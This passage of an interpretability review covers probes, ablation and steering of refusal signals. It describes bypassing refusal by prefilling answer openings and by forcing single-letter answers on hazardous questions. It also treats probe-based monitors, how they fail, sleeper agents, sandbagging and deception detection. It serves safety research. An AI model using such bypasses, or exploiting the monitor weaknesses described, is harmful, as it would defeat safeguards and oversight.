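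Across the six properties, the probe's accuracy was almost unrelated to how much damage removing a property caused, although six cases are too few to rule out a relationship.

Whether a signal counts as unused also depends on the task. In the experiment above, BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the word was hidden, as it is during BERT's training, removing information about phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 1.5 points, slightly more than removing random directions did.

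Removal can also delete more than the researcher intended. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave the deleted labels back to the model and retrained its output layer. Accuracy recovered fully when the labels were 12 types of parts of speech, but only to 74% when they were grammatical relations, so removing the relations had deleted something else as well. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) repeated the work with two newer removal methods. Both made the property about as hard to read as the original method did but disturbed the model much less, so some of the original damage may have come from the method.

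If removing a signal doesn't change the model's behaviour, Ravichander and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't need that property for the task. Barez and colleagues warn that the model may still be using it, because another copy or another route through the network can preserve the behaviour. These views are compatible, since a model with two copies of a signal may use both without needing either one.

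### Detecting, adding and removing

Researchers can test whether a direction detects a behaviour, whether adding it changes the behaviour, and whether removing it does. A direction can pass some of these tests and fail others.

Suppose a model refuses whenever the first number in a two-number activation is above zero. The second number reflects only how bluntly the user wrote the request. The harmful requests in the training data happened to be blunter, so the difference of means points along (1, 3). Now take two requests with neutral wording, a harmful one at (1, 0) and a harmless one at (−1, 0):

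- **Detecting:** the dot products with (1, 3) are 1 and −1, so the direction separates the requests.
- **Adding:** adding twice the direction to the harmless request gives (1, 6), and the model refuses.
- **Removing:** taking the direction out of the harmful request leaves (0.9, −0.3), and the model still refuses.

The model doesn't use most of the direction. Adding the direction still affects refusal because a small part of it is used, and the researcher can scale it up as much as necessary. Removing it takes away only a tenth of the value that determines whether the model refuses.

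An experiment posted to an online forum in 2026 ran all three tests on directions for refusal and sycophancy. Steering along the directions changed the behaviour in every case, but removing them often did not reduce it:

| Model and behaviour | Removing the difference of means | Removing the logistic-regression direction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, refusal | Reduced it | Reduced it |
| Gemma 2, refusal | Raised it by 3 points | Reduced it |
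| Llama 3, sycophancy | Reduced it | No effect |
| Mistral 7B, refusal | Failed | Failed at three of four checkpoints |

Neither way of finding a direction was reliably better. The difference of means in Mistral couldn't detect refusal (its AUROC was 0.49), so it is no surprise that it also failed the removal test. In Gemma, the researcher removed the direction in which the activations varied most within each group, then recomputed the difference of means. Removing this new direction lowered refusals by 17 points, which suggests that the original had picked up an irrelevant difference, as in the toy example. The experiment was small, with one researcher, two behaviours and a handful of models, so it shows that the tests can disagree but not how often they do.

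*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) studied medical errors that a probe could detect in a model's activations. Erasing the direction that carried this information lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, and the effect was specific to that direction, so the model was apparently using the information. Yet adding a fixed direction didn't correct the errors. The paper also cites Nadaf's finding of the reverse case, where steering works even though a probe can't read the property.

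Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used a sparse autoencoder to break down the activations of Gemma-2-9B and looked for features that match a truth probe. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model flipped up to 27% of the model's outputs. Removing the same number of features flipped 6% when they mattered only to the probe and 1% when they were chosen at random. Removing the probe-only features mainly changed the probe's reading. The rise in Yin and colleagues' refusal score after ablation may partly reflect the same effect.

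Negative results also need careful interpretation. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), the language model Minerva-7B gave false answers to 25 prompts although the true answer was detectable inside it. Removing the direction of a probe that distinguishes true premises from false ones restored none of the true answers, while removing the direction of the false answer's token restored 11. But strengthening a signal about truth would be a more natural way to test whether it can make the model answer truthfully than removing it. Removing the false token's direction also directly weakens the false answer, so the 11 restored answers don't prove that anything had been suppressing the true ones.

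An intervention may also fail because it is too weak. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a probe could read the truth perfectly while the model answered a rival's questions falsely. Adding the truth direction at up to 8.6% of the activation's typical length had no consistent effect. The model never told the rival the truth before the intervention, so the experiment could detect only an increase in truthful answers, and an addition this small may not have been enough to cause one.

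Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction passes all three tests, which makes it one of the best-supported signals in this field. But a fall in the refusal signal doesn't necessarily explain a harmful answer. The remaining signal may still have been strong enough for a refusal, or something else may have determined the output. To find out, researchers would have to restore the signal where it fell and check whether the model then refuses, while controlling for the effects of the patch itself.

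### What a probe can do without a causal role

A monitor can work with a signal that the model never uses, just as a barometer predicts rain without causing it. Barez and colleagues give the example of a *sleeper agent*, a model trained to behave normally when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and harmfully when it gives 2024. MacDiarmid and colleagues built a detector for it from pairs of short exchanges in which the model is asked whether it is doing something dangerous and replies yes or no. These exchanges included neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour, but the detector identified the triggered cases with an AUROC above 0.99.

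A monitor can work even if the model doesn't use the monitored direction, as long as the signal continues to accompany the behaviour. This is less certain for an unused signal, because further training could change or erase it without affecting anything the model does. The monitor would then fail even though the behaviour remained. This is a reason to run causal tests on a monitor's direction, even if the monitor already works well.

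Probes can also find candidates for causal tests with little compute. A probe can score every attention head from a single run of the model, whereas ablating the heads one at a time takes a separate run for each. The candidates are imperfect but better than random. In Chameleon-7B, the single-direction probe covered a range of layers that included the important one. Tiwari and colleagues found that probe weights alone were a poor guide to which features the model uses, but that they could identify substantially more of those features by combining the weights with statistics on how active each feature is.

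### Does probing count as mechanistic evidence?

Earlier intervention studies reached different conclusions about whether probes find what a model uses. Belinkov's review contrasts Elazar and colleagues' results with those of Giulianelli and colleagues, who used a probe for whether a subject is singular or plural to adjust a language model's activations. The model then did better on tests of subject-verb agreement, so in that case the probe had found something useful. The two results concern different properties and models, so both could be right.

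Two recent reviews disagree about whether probing alone belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal computation produces its behaviour. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) includes it. One of the two main approaches the review describes is to start from a concept and look for the corresponding parts of the network, often with probes. Barez and colleagues exclude probing on its own because it generally doesn't provide an actionable understanding of the mechanism.

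The disagreement is mostly about the name, since both reviews recommend using probes to generate hypotheses and interventions to test them. *Representation Without Control* (2026) likewise treats reading and steering together as a stronger test than either alone.

The difference between a signal that a probe can read and one that the model uses matters more when someone uses a probe to judge whether a model is safe. Barez and colleagues approve of using probes for detection and auditing, but list evaluating safety from probing results as an inappropriate use. The two positions are consistent if a positive reading only prompts a closer look. A negative reading can't support a claim that the model is safe, because the probe may have missed the signal, or the dangerous behaviour may not depend on the signal the probe was built to read.

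## Is a lost signal pushed down, or only outweighed?

Switching off a component restores a signal only if the component was lowering it. Researchers have proposed several such components for refusal and truthfulness, but nobody has traced one from its trigger to its effect on the output. That kind of evidence does exist for a much simpler case, an attention head that lowers the scores of repeated words.

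### A head that lowers repeated words

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied one head in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small. When the text so far is "All's fair in love and", the head works in three steps:

1. Earlier components predict a word that is already in the text, here "love".
2. This prediction directs the head's attention back to the earlier "love".
3. The head's output lowers the score of "love", which makes the right word, "war", more likely.

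All three conditions for suppression hold. The prediction is readable with the logit lens before the head acts, it is weaker afterwards, and the head caused the drop.

McDougall and colleagues first checked these steps on ordinary web text, sampling from the 5% of positions where the head helped the model most. In 80% of the sample, the model was predicting a word from earlier in the text, the head attended to that word, and the word was among the ten whose scores the head lowered most.

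A sample can't show what a head does everywhere, so they also calculated its behaviour from its weights. When the head attends to a token, it should lower that token's score. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, the token was among the ten whose scores the head lowered most. When the model predicts a token that is already in the text, the head should attend to that token. For 95.7% of tokens, the prediction drew the head's attention to the matching token more strongly than to any other.

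Finally, they deleted everything the head does except copy suppression and measured how far the model's predictions shifted:

effect explained = 1 − (shift when only copy suppression remains) / (shift when the head's whole effect is gone)

If removing the head's entire effect shifts the predictions by 0.10, and keeping only its copy suppression reduces that shift to 0.02, then copy suppression explains 80% of the head's effect. The measured figure was 76.9%.

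That figure depends on the measure. When McDougall and colleagues counted how much the model's error changed at each word, in either direction, copy suppression explained only 45%. Their deletions also preserved more than half of the effect of many other late heads, although this head had the highest figure. They found signs of copy suppression in other models, but it was weaker in Pythia. They don't have a detailed account of how it works outside GPT-2 Small.

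The middle step matters most for judging other claims of suppression, because it makes the head respond to the signal it lowers. McDougall and colleagues tested this by removing three heads that copy a name into the output. The suppressing heads then attended less to that name and suppressed it less, which explained 39% of the model's self-repair.

The evidence on Yin and colleagues' refusal suppression heads shows only that they write against refusal, not that they do so in response to a refusal signal. A head that wrote the same vector for every request would get the same negative score. To test whether the heads respond to the signal, researchers could strengthen it just before such a head and check whether the head then writes more strongly against refusal.

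### When the head forms in training

McDougall and colleagues didn't know why models develop these heads. One possibility they suggested was that models first learn to copy words too freely and then learn to suppress the copying. They proposed testing this on versions of a model saved during training.

*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, October 2026) examined saved copies of three Pythia models. The models had to complete sentences that mention two people, one of them twice. If Mary and John go to a store and John then gives someone a drink, the model should name Mary, who has appeared only once. After 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps, the 160-million-parameter model preferred the right name in only 31.7% of prompts, although its predictions of ordinary text were steadily improving.

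They picked out the head that helped the finished model most on this task, then traced it back through training:

| Training step | Head's attention to the repeated name | Head's direct effect on that name's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.021 | −0.016 |
| 2,000 | 0.009 | −0.034 |
| 3,000 | 0.849 | −1.338 |
| 143,000 | 0.934 | −6.220 |

At step 2,000, other heads were already copying the repeated name into the output. Dahiya and Blondin replaced the outputs of 21 of these heads with average outputs from prompts in which no name was repeated. This raised the correct name's lead over the repeated one by 1.09. Doing the same to each of 200 sets of similar heads raised it by at most 0.06.

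In the early mistakes, the right name therefore seems to have been outweighed. The copying heads gave the repeated name more support than the right name had, and almost nothing reduced that support. Suppression came later and helped the model answer correctly, so a component that lowers a signal isn't necessarily faulty.

Dahiya and Blondin tested whether the late head was enough to correct the early model by copying the head's final weights into the model at its worst point in training. This closed 35% of the gap to the finished model's lead. In the 410-million- and 1-billion-parameter models, it closed 68% and 41%, respectively. Transplanting eight randomly chosen heads closed −5%, 11% and 6% of the gap in the three models. Multiplying the early head's own output by 16 barely helped, so the head had to learn a different computation rather than just a stronger version of the same one.

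Copying appears before suppression, which fits the idea that suppression develops to correct indiscriminate copying. Dahiya and Blondin don't claim to know why copying comes first, and they note that the order could come from the training data. They chose their head for its effect on the right name's lead, and didn't directly test whether the predicted name triggers it, as it does in GPT-2 Small.

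Their study also shows that a direction found by a probe does not necessarily cause the model's mistakes. At step 2,000, a linear probe could read from the activations whether a name had appeared before. If the direction the probe used had caused the mistakes, removing it should have reduced them. But removing four times the direction lowered accuracy from 31.7% to 23.0%, while removing random directions had almost no effect.

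### A signal can also be written less

Negation makes a model reject an answer it would normally give, so it is a natural place to look for suppression. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models on prompts such as "An animal that cannot fly is a". The models preferred the right answer on 45% to 58% of these prompts, compared with 92% to 97% of the versions without negation.

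The models did process the negation. Adding it moved the scores towards the right answer in at least 95% of cases, but often not far enough to make that answer score highest. Zhou and colleagues traced much of the failure to attention in later layers, which promoted words that commonly go with the rest of the sentence, such as "bird" with "fly". When they stopped these layers from bringing in information from earlier tokens, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 50.5% to 67.8%. This is the best result across all possible starting layers for the intervention, so it somewhat overstates the gain. This is a clear case of outweighing, because the models processed the negation correctly but other processing determined the output.

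Zhou and colleagues found two mechanisms in cases where the models handled negation correctly. The attention layers in the middle of the network suppressed words related to the rejected concept, but they mainly promoted alternatives, such as solids and liquids for "not gas".

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, describe another way for an answer to lose support. They asked questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?". Certain attention heads normally attend to "Spain" and retrieve "Madrid". Negation made these heads attend less to "Spain" and write less of "Madrid", while other components promoted a different city. When the researchers restored the information these heads normally carry over from "Spain", the model favoured "Madrid" again.

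Yoon and colleagues call this suppression, but in the mechanism they describe, the heads add less of the "Madrid" signal, and nothing subtracts from it once it has formed. When the reduction was too small, the model repeated "Madrid". This happened more often when the model had been more confident in its original answer.

Take a toy model that refuses whenever its refusal score is higher than its compliance score. A harmful request can then get through in three ways:

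| | Refusal score midway | Change in later layers | Final refusal score | Final compliance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model refuses | 5 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Refusal pushed down | 5 | −3 | 2 | 4 |
| Refusal written less | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Refusal outweighed | 5 | 0 | 5 | 7 |

A probe on the last layer gives the same reading whether refusal was pushed down or earlier layers wrote less of it. Ablation doesn't always distinguish suppression from outweighing either. Removing either a component that subtracts 3 from refusal or one that adds 3 to compliance makes the model refuse again. A drop in harmful answers after an ablation, such as the one Yin and colleagues measured, could therefore reflect either suppression or outweighing. To distinguish them, researchers need to measure the refusal score before and after the component acts, with a probe they didn't use to choose the component.

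### When the opening of the answer is fixed

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) studies the loss of refusal in small chat models, which comply with harmful requests when the opening of their answer is fixed for them. Its set of controls is unusually full. Most of the experiments used a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model normally refused all 100 harmful test requests, but it refused only 3 when the opening was fixed.

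A probe at the end of the request still gave a high score for harm. Kwon points out that this was guaranteed, because the fixed opening comes after the request and an activation can't depend on later tokens. It is unclear why the harmfulness signal no longer led to a refusal. The fixed opening might trigger a part of the model that suppresses refusal. Or the model might be continuing the text it has been given, with a tendency to refuse that is too weak to make it stop.

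Kwon found some evidence of outweighing by using a weaker opening, after which the model refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and answered 29. The model was more likely to refuse requests with higher harm scores, with an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.72 depending on the layer. Request length and the number of alarming words had almost no predictive value. If the harmfulness signal were competing with another influence, a stronger signal would make refusal more likely, but the same would happen if a component subtracted a fixed amount from the signal. The sample of 70 requests is also small.

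### Putting the signal back

If the harmfulness signal is missing from the answer, adding it there should bring refusals back. Kwon added the harm direction to the answer's tokens at layer 12, and the model refused 48% of the harmful requests. Adding random directions of the same length, at right angles to the harm direction, led to refusals 14% of the time on average.

The gap of 34 percentage points (95% interval 22 to 46) shows that the harm direction has an effect of its own. But the random directions account for nearly a third of the 48% refusal rate. Kwon tried 24 of them, with refusal rates from 0% to 60%, so at least one produced more refusals than the harm direction. A study that tried only one random direction could have picked that one and found no effect, or picked one at 0% and overstated the effect.

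The original harm direction came from requests that overlapped with the test set, so Kwon computed a new one from 200 other requests and tested it on 100 requests not used to compute it. The model refused 42% of them with this direction, compared with 13% with random directions, so the result doesn't depend on the overlap.

Where Kwon added the direction also mattered. Adding it to the whole text, including the request, raised refusals of harmful requests to 58%, but the model then refused 40% of harmless requests as well. With the addition limited to the answer, it refused 12% of them. Within the answer, the first half was enough:

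| Where Kwon added the harm direction | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|
| Whole answer | 41% |
| First half | 42% |
| Second half, at double strength | 6% |
| First token only | 9% |

This test used a slightly different setup, which is why the figure for the whole answer is 41% here and not 48%. In a related test, adding the direction only to the tokens the model wrote itself, and not to the fixed opening, restored refusal in at most 3% of cases.

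Kwon also replaced the entire activation at the start of the answer with the average activation from harmful requests, and the model refused 100% of the time. It refused just as often when the replacement was the average from *harmless* requests. Both replacements disrupted the continuation, and the model went back to refusing, so the result isn't evidence that restoring the lost state is enough to cause a refusal.

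The harmless replacement is an important control for any experiment that counts refusals, because many kinds of disturbance can cause a refusal, especially in a small chat model. Activation patching on factual questions is less prone to this problem, because a random disturbance is unlikely to make a model pick the right answer from several.

Damaging a model can also make its refusals disappear. When Kwon removed the model's entire first attention layer, the refusal rate fell to zero because the model was writing nonsense. Reading the text was the only way to tell this failure from a real loss of refusal. Removing any one of the 336 attention heads left every refusal in place.

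One other intervention passed its control. Kwon took the average difference between the activations of normal refusals and those of answers with a fixed opening, then added it to the model's activations over the first half of the answer. On requests not used to compute the difference, the model refused 74% of the time, compared with 0% for random vectors of the same length. Refusals of harmless requests rose only from 12% to 18%.

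However, this difference contains everything the fixed opening changed, not just refusal. Adding it may work largely by cancelling the opening. Kwon could test this by computing the same difference from harmless requests, where there is no refusal to transfer. If adding that difference also made the model refuse harmful requests, cancelling the opening would be enough to restore refusal.

### Cutting attention to the opening

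These additions don't show whether the fixed opening pushes refusal down or only outweighs it, because a strong enough addition could restore refusal in either case. To settle this, Kwon removed the opening's influence by stopping new tokens from attending to it while the model wrote the first part of its answer.

Removing attention from any token changes a model's computation, because each head's attention always adds up to 1 and the remaining tokens get more of it. As a control, Kwon made a matched cut, removing the same amount of attention from tokens in the request. The amounts had to match because some tokens, such as the first one in the text, receive far more attention than others.

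| Qwen2.5-1.5B chat model | Requests refused | Answers with harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| No cut | 3% | 51% |
| Attention to the fixed opening cut | 24% | 18% |
| Matched cut | 1% | 50% |

The fixed opening therefore affects the answer through attention, and general damage doesn't explain the result. Suppression could still explain it. The opening might activate heads that lower refusal, and cutting attention to the opening would then restore the refusal.

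To test this, Kwon repeated the experiment on the base version of the same model, which has had no safety training and so no trained refusal to suppress. Harmful content fell from 64% to 25% when Kwon cut attention to the opening, and stayed at 64% with the matched cut. In a 7-billion-parameter base model, it fell from 68% to 30% when Kwon cut attention to the opening, and to 66% with the matched cut.

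The base models depended on the opening about as much as the chat model did. Most of the effect is therefore ordinary text continuation, which doesn't require a special mechanism for lowering refusal.

Safety training did add something. Kwon measured where the probability went after the cut made the harmful continuation less likely:

share going to refusal = rise in probability of refusal words / fall in probability of the harmful continuation

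The share was 0.24 in the chat model and 0.03 in the base model, so safety training did give the chat model a tendency to refuse, but a small one. The measurement can't show whether the opening had been suppressing that tendency or whether the model simply refuses when it loses track of the context.

A similar test on the MLP blocks shows that the conclusion can depend on the choice of intervention. Kwon took the average difference between normal answers and answers with a fixed opening, and added it to the MLP outputs. Refusals in the chat model rose from 3% to 47%. Kwon then changed only the part of the MLP blocks' input that came from attending to the opening. The harmful continuation became less likely, by 21 percentage points in the chat model and 25 in the base model, but refusal words gained only 0.26 points. The rise to 47% came from adding a refusal-like state, so it doesn't show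 that the blocks had been suppressing one.

The base-model control shows that a model *can* depend on the opening without any suppression of refusal, so suppression isn't needed as the main explanation, but a chat model could still have a little of both. Even with the cut, 76% of requests to the chat model received something other than a refusal, so most of its compliance remains unexplained. This is partly because the cut can't affect the first new token, which the model computes at the last token of the fixed opening. After that, each new word gives the model more text to continue.

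In the 7-billion-parameter chat model, cutting attention to the opening eliminated harmful content but didn't increase refusals. This fits ordinary continuation better than suppression, because a suppressed refusal should have returned once the model stopped attending to the opening.

### The token itself can move the score

Kwon also tracked the harm direction through the answer, much as Yin and colleagues tracked refusal through a model's thinking. The projection onto the direction was 2.80 at the start of a normal answer to a harmful request, but only 0.22 with the fixed opening. On its own, this drop would look like the signal collapsing at the point where the model goes wrong.

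When Kwon instead fixed a harmless opening on an unrelated subject, the projection fell further, to −0.82. So the low value is not specific to the opening that leads to harmful answers, and may largely reflect which token is at that position.

Suppose a refusal score is the sum of two parts, one that depends on the current token and one that depends on what the model is about to do. The word "I" adds 3, "Okay" adds 0, and an upcoming refusal adds 1. A model that is about to refuse then scores 4 at "I" and 1 at "Okay". The score is 3 lower at "Okay", even though the upcoming refusal adds the same amount at both words.

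The same objection applies to Yang and colleagues' onset refusal collapse. Comparing refused and answered requests at the same token avoids this problem. At "Okay", the toy model would score 1 before a refusal and 0 before an answer, and that difference of 1 is the signal of interest.

### When the answer has to be a letter

An instruction about the form of an answer can have a similar effect to a fixed opening. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (November 2026), Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They asked the same questions with and without the answer options. The models almost never refused the multiple-choice version, even for questions that Llama refused most of the time in open form. In this version, Llama also answered those questions correctly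 about as often as the ones it never refused.

The main cause was the instruction to reply with a single letter, rather than the options themselves. Nearly all of Llama's refusals begin with "I". On questions it usually refused in open form, the probability that its reply would begin with "I" was about 0.5 when the prompt contained only the question and the options. Adding the instruction lowered it to about 0.05. The effect was the same whether the instruction came from the system or the user, and across three different wordings.

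The refusal signal inside the model is also weaker when the instruction is present. At layer 11, the activations for usually refused questions had a cosine similarity to the refusal direction of 0.11 to 0.12 in open form and about 0.035 in multiple-choice form. Harmless questions scored about 0.03. Epifantsev and colleagues measured both forms at the same template token, so the token's identity can't explain the difference. In Qwen3-8B, the difference was much smaller and less certain.

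Epifantsev and colleagues conclude that selecting a letter suppresses refusal. To test this, they ablated the ten Llama heads that contribute most to the answer letters' scores. The probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and the probability of "I" rose from 0.007 to 0.05. Ablating random heads in the same layers had little effect. In Qwen3-8B, refusal didn't return.

This is better evidence for outweighing than for suppression. The probabilities of all next words add up to 1, so when the letters become less likely, other words become more likely even if their own scores haven't changed. The rise to 0.05 is also small compared with the 0.5 that Llama reached without the instruction. The ablated heads are in layers 24 to 31, so they can't have caused the weak refusal signal at layer 11. The model may never have built up the signal at that layer.

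Measuring the score of "I" before the model converts scores into probabilities would help distinguish the two explanations. If ablating the letter heads raised that score, the heads had been pushing refusal down. If it only lowered the letters' scores, the heads had been outweighing refusal.

Whether the signal is pushed down or only outweighed, a model's multiple-choice score on hazardous questions measures what the model knows, and is weak evidence of whether it would refuse the same questions if they were open-ended.

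### Which control tests which explanation

Almost every intervention in Kwon's study changed the model's behaviour, and the controls determined what each change meant:

| Rival explanation | Control | Result in Kwon's study |
|---|---|---|
| Any addition of that size restores refusal | Random directions of the same length | 14% refused, against 48% with the harm direction: explains part of the effect |
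| The patch only breaks the continuation | Patch from harmless requests | 100% refused with either patch: explains the whole effect |
| Losing that much attention damages the model | Matched cut | Harmful content stayed at 50%, against 18% with the real cut: ruled out |
| The opening triggers suppression learned in safety training | Base model without safety training | Harmful content fell from 64% to 25% there too: not needed for most of the effect |
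| The direction works only on the requests it came from | Held-out requests | 42% refused, against 13% with random directions: ruled out |
| The score reflects the token at that position | Harmless opening | −0.82, against 0.22 with the harmful opening: not ruled out |

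## When does a probe stop measuring what it was trained to measure?

Kwon's harm score may have partly reflected the current token instead of harm. Other probes can also stop tracking the intended property when the prompts, task or model differ from those they were trained on.

### Shortcuts in the training data

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained classifiers to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, using the last layer's activation at the prompt's last token. The harmless prompts came from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, and the harmful ones from a single safety test set. On new prompts from the same sources, accuracy was above 98%. Then they tried prompts from other sources:

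| Model | Harmful training prompts | Flagged in HarmBench (harmful) | Flagged in AdvBench (harmful) | Flagged in Dolly (harmless) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 29.0% | 41.7% | 14.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 7.5% | 15.2% | 5.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | BeaverTailsEval | 16.5% | 21.7% | 20.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 0.0% | 1.2% | 10.2% |

A threshold that transfers poorly could explain some of these low figures. But if a classifier still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones, a threshold that flagged 10% of the harmless prompts would flag nearly all the harmful ones. The last classifier in the table flagged more harmless prompts than harmful ones, so its ranking had also failed, at least among its highest scores.

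To find out what the classifiers had learned, Wang, Wei and colleagues had GPT-4o make harmful prompts harmless while keeping their grammar and length. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A Llama-3.1-8B classifier trained on Alpaca and AdvBench still flagged 79.4% of the rewritten AdvBench prompts. When GPT-4o then rephrased the same harmless content, the classifier flagged only 4.0%, so it had relied heavily on phrasing. Single words also affected the classifiers, which raised false alarms on 40% to 80% of harmless XSTest questions, such as how to kill a Python process.

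A classifier that only counts words and short phrases, without access to the model's activations, scored between 84% and 100% on prompts from familiar sources. A probe's 98% accuracy on such prompts is therefore weak evidence that the model represents harm. The model may still represent harm along a direction the probes didn't learn, because phrasing was enough to separate their training data.

Classifiers can perform worse on a new dataset even after training on many others, although training on more sources should make shortcuts less useful. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) collected 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets and tested classifiers on each dataset after training them on the rest. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) reports that the AUROC was 8 to 16 points lower than in ordinary cross-validation, where every dataset contributes to both training and testing. *When Benchmarks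 Lie* also identified sparse-autoencoder features that served as dataset shortcuts, but found that they did not cause the gap. Removing the shortcuts a researcher can identify may therefore not repair a probe.

David and Fomin tried changing the prompt instead. They added an instruction after the user's message and read the activation at the end of it. The figures below are for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over nine datasets that the probe had not been trained on:

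| Added text | Change in AUROC, in points |
|---|---|
| An unrelated fact about the ocean | −0.1 |
| An instruction to read the message carefully | −0.4 |
| An instruction to classify the message as A or B | +3.6 |
| An instruction to classify it as malicious or benign | +3.8 |

The letters A and B worked about as well as the real labels, even though they had no stated meaning. David and Fomin suggest that an instruction to classify aligns the directions that separate harmful from harmless prompts in different datasets. In Gemma-4-12B, the instruction raised a probe's AUROC on an unseen source from 0.74 to 0.93. This explanation fits Llama less well, because its AUROC on an unseen source was already 0.93 without the instruction.

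Even without added text, the Llama probe's AUROC on HarmBench was 0.81, which looks much better than the results of Wang, Wei and colleagues. The two studies don't contradict each other, because the Llama probe was trained on many more sources and AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold.

### Reading the next words

A probe at the last token of the prompt can predict a refusal by detecting which word the model is about to write.

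Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, tested Qwen3-1.7B on 784 factual questions. The model answered 235 correctly, answered 402 wrongly, and declined 147 for lack of knowledge, not for safety. A probe on the last layer separated the refusals from the wrong answers with an accuracy 7.4 percentage points higher than the best classifier that used only the question, so the probe was using information that the question alone didn't provide.

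Kazei ran the probe's weights through the model's output layer, as the logit lens does with an activation. The ten highest-scoring tokens were all forms of the word "as". Nearly all of the model's refusals began with "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023", so the probe had learned the direction that produces this opening.

An intervention supported this reading. Kazei took 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly and added the probe's direction once, at the last token of the prompt. At a strength of 0.9 times the activation's average length, 97% of the replies opened like a refusal, but only 30% were refusals, and the others went on to give an answer. Random directions of the same length did not have this effect. When Kazei instead forced the opening words without changing any activation, about a third of the replies again became refusals. The direction seems to determine the first words,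 with the rest following from ordinary text continuation.

If someone trained this model to decline in different words, the probe could indicate a large drop in refusals even if the model declined just as often. Yin and colleagues' probe may have a similar problem because they identified refusals by stock phrases.

A fair test would compare refusals and answers that begin with the same words. For example, "As of 2023" can introduce either an admission of ignorance or a fact. If a probe separates refusals from answers even when the next word is the same, it must be using more information than that word. Ri and colleagues' probes at the first thinking token come close to this test, because that token was a weak predictor of the outcome.

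### More than one direction

A linear probe measures one direction, but refusal may involve several. Kazei cites Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), who found a set of directions, far from parallel, that can steer safety refusals.

Kazei found something similar for refusals from lack of knowledge, using directions from three sources: the probe, a sparse-autoencoder feature associated with the word "as", and a direct search for a vector that makes refusal openings likely. The directions were 50 to 81 degrees apart, yet each could make most wrong answers open like refusals. The probe's direction needed about twice the strength of the feature's to do this.

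The three directions that work may do so partly through a shared component, so they aren't necessarily three separate refusal signals. The cosine similarity between the probe's direction and the feature's was 0.25, small but far above the 0.02 or so expected by chance.

If there are several signals, a probe can miss some of them. Suppose a model represents a coming refusal in the first number of its activation for weapons requests and in the second for fraud requests. A probe trained only on weapons requests would have the weights (1, 0). A fraud request that the model is about to refuse might have the activation (0, 3), which scores 0, the same as a harmless request at (0, 0). Training on both topics could give the weights (1, 1), which detect either signal.

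Linear probes cannot detect some patterns, however varied their training data. Suppose harmful requests have the activations (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and harmless ones have (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), so every linear probe gives them the same average score. Multiplying the two numbers in each activation separates the groups perfectly, because the product is 1 for harmful requests and −1 for harmless ones.

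Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, built a probe that includes such products:

score = b + Σ wᵢzᵢ + Σ wᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ + …

Here the z's are the numbers in the activation, and the later terms multiply up to five of them together. Oldfield and colleagues compared this probe with a linear one on WildGuardMix, a large collection of prompts, many of them disguised attacks. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of alarms that are correct:

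| Model | Linear probe, validation | Linear probe, test | Probe with products, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 97.8 | 88.0 | 88.9 |
| Qwen3-30B | 95.8 | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 97.4 | 86.7 | 88.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 95.1 | 83.2 | 84.5 |

The products added at most 1.4 points overall, although the gain in accuracy reached 10% for particular categories of harm in some models. A linear probe may therefore miss certain kinds of harm even when its average looks fine. But the choice of data made a much larger difference than the form of the probe. The validation prompts came from the same pool as the training prompts, and the linear probe scored 10 to 12 points lower on the separate test set.

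### Deception and awareness of being tested

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to detect deceptive replies. Data for such probes often come from invented scenarios, so a probe may respond to signs that a scenario is artificial.

A deception probe that does well on datasets designed to study deception could be partly detecting their artificial setting, and might then do worse on deception in real use. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) built a probe for whether Llama-3.3-70B represents a prompt as a test or as real use, then applied it to four such datasets. It classified as tests all of the prompts about insider trading, 94% of those about sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), 81% of the role-playing prompts and 37% of a set about lying. In scripted conversations, the probe also tended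 to score deceptive replies as more test-like than honest ones.

The test-awareness probe's direction is the difference between the model's mean activations on "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as whether it knows it is being evaluated. On a separate set of test and real-use prompts, the probe's AUROC was 0.816, compared with 0.584 for prompt length and 0.517 for random directions. The 0.816 figure is probably somewhat too high, because Nguyen and colleagues used the same set to choose the probe's layer.

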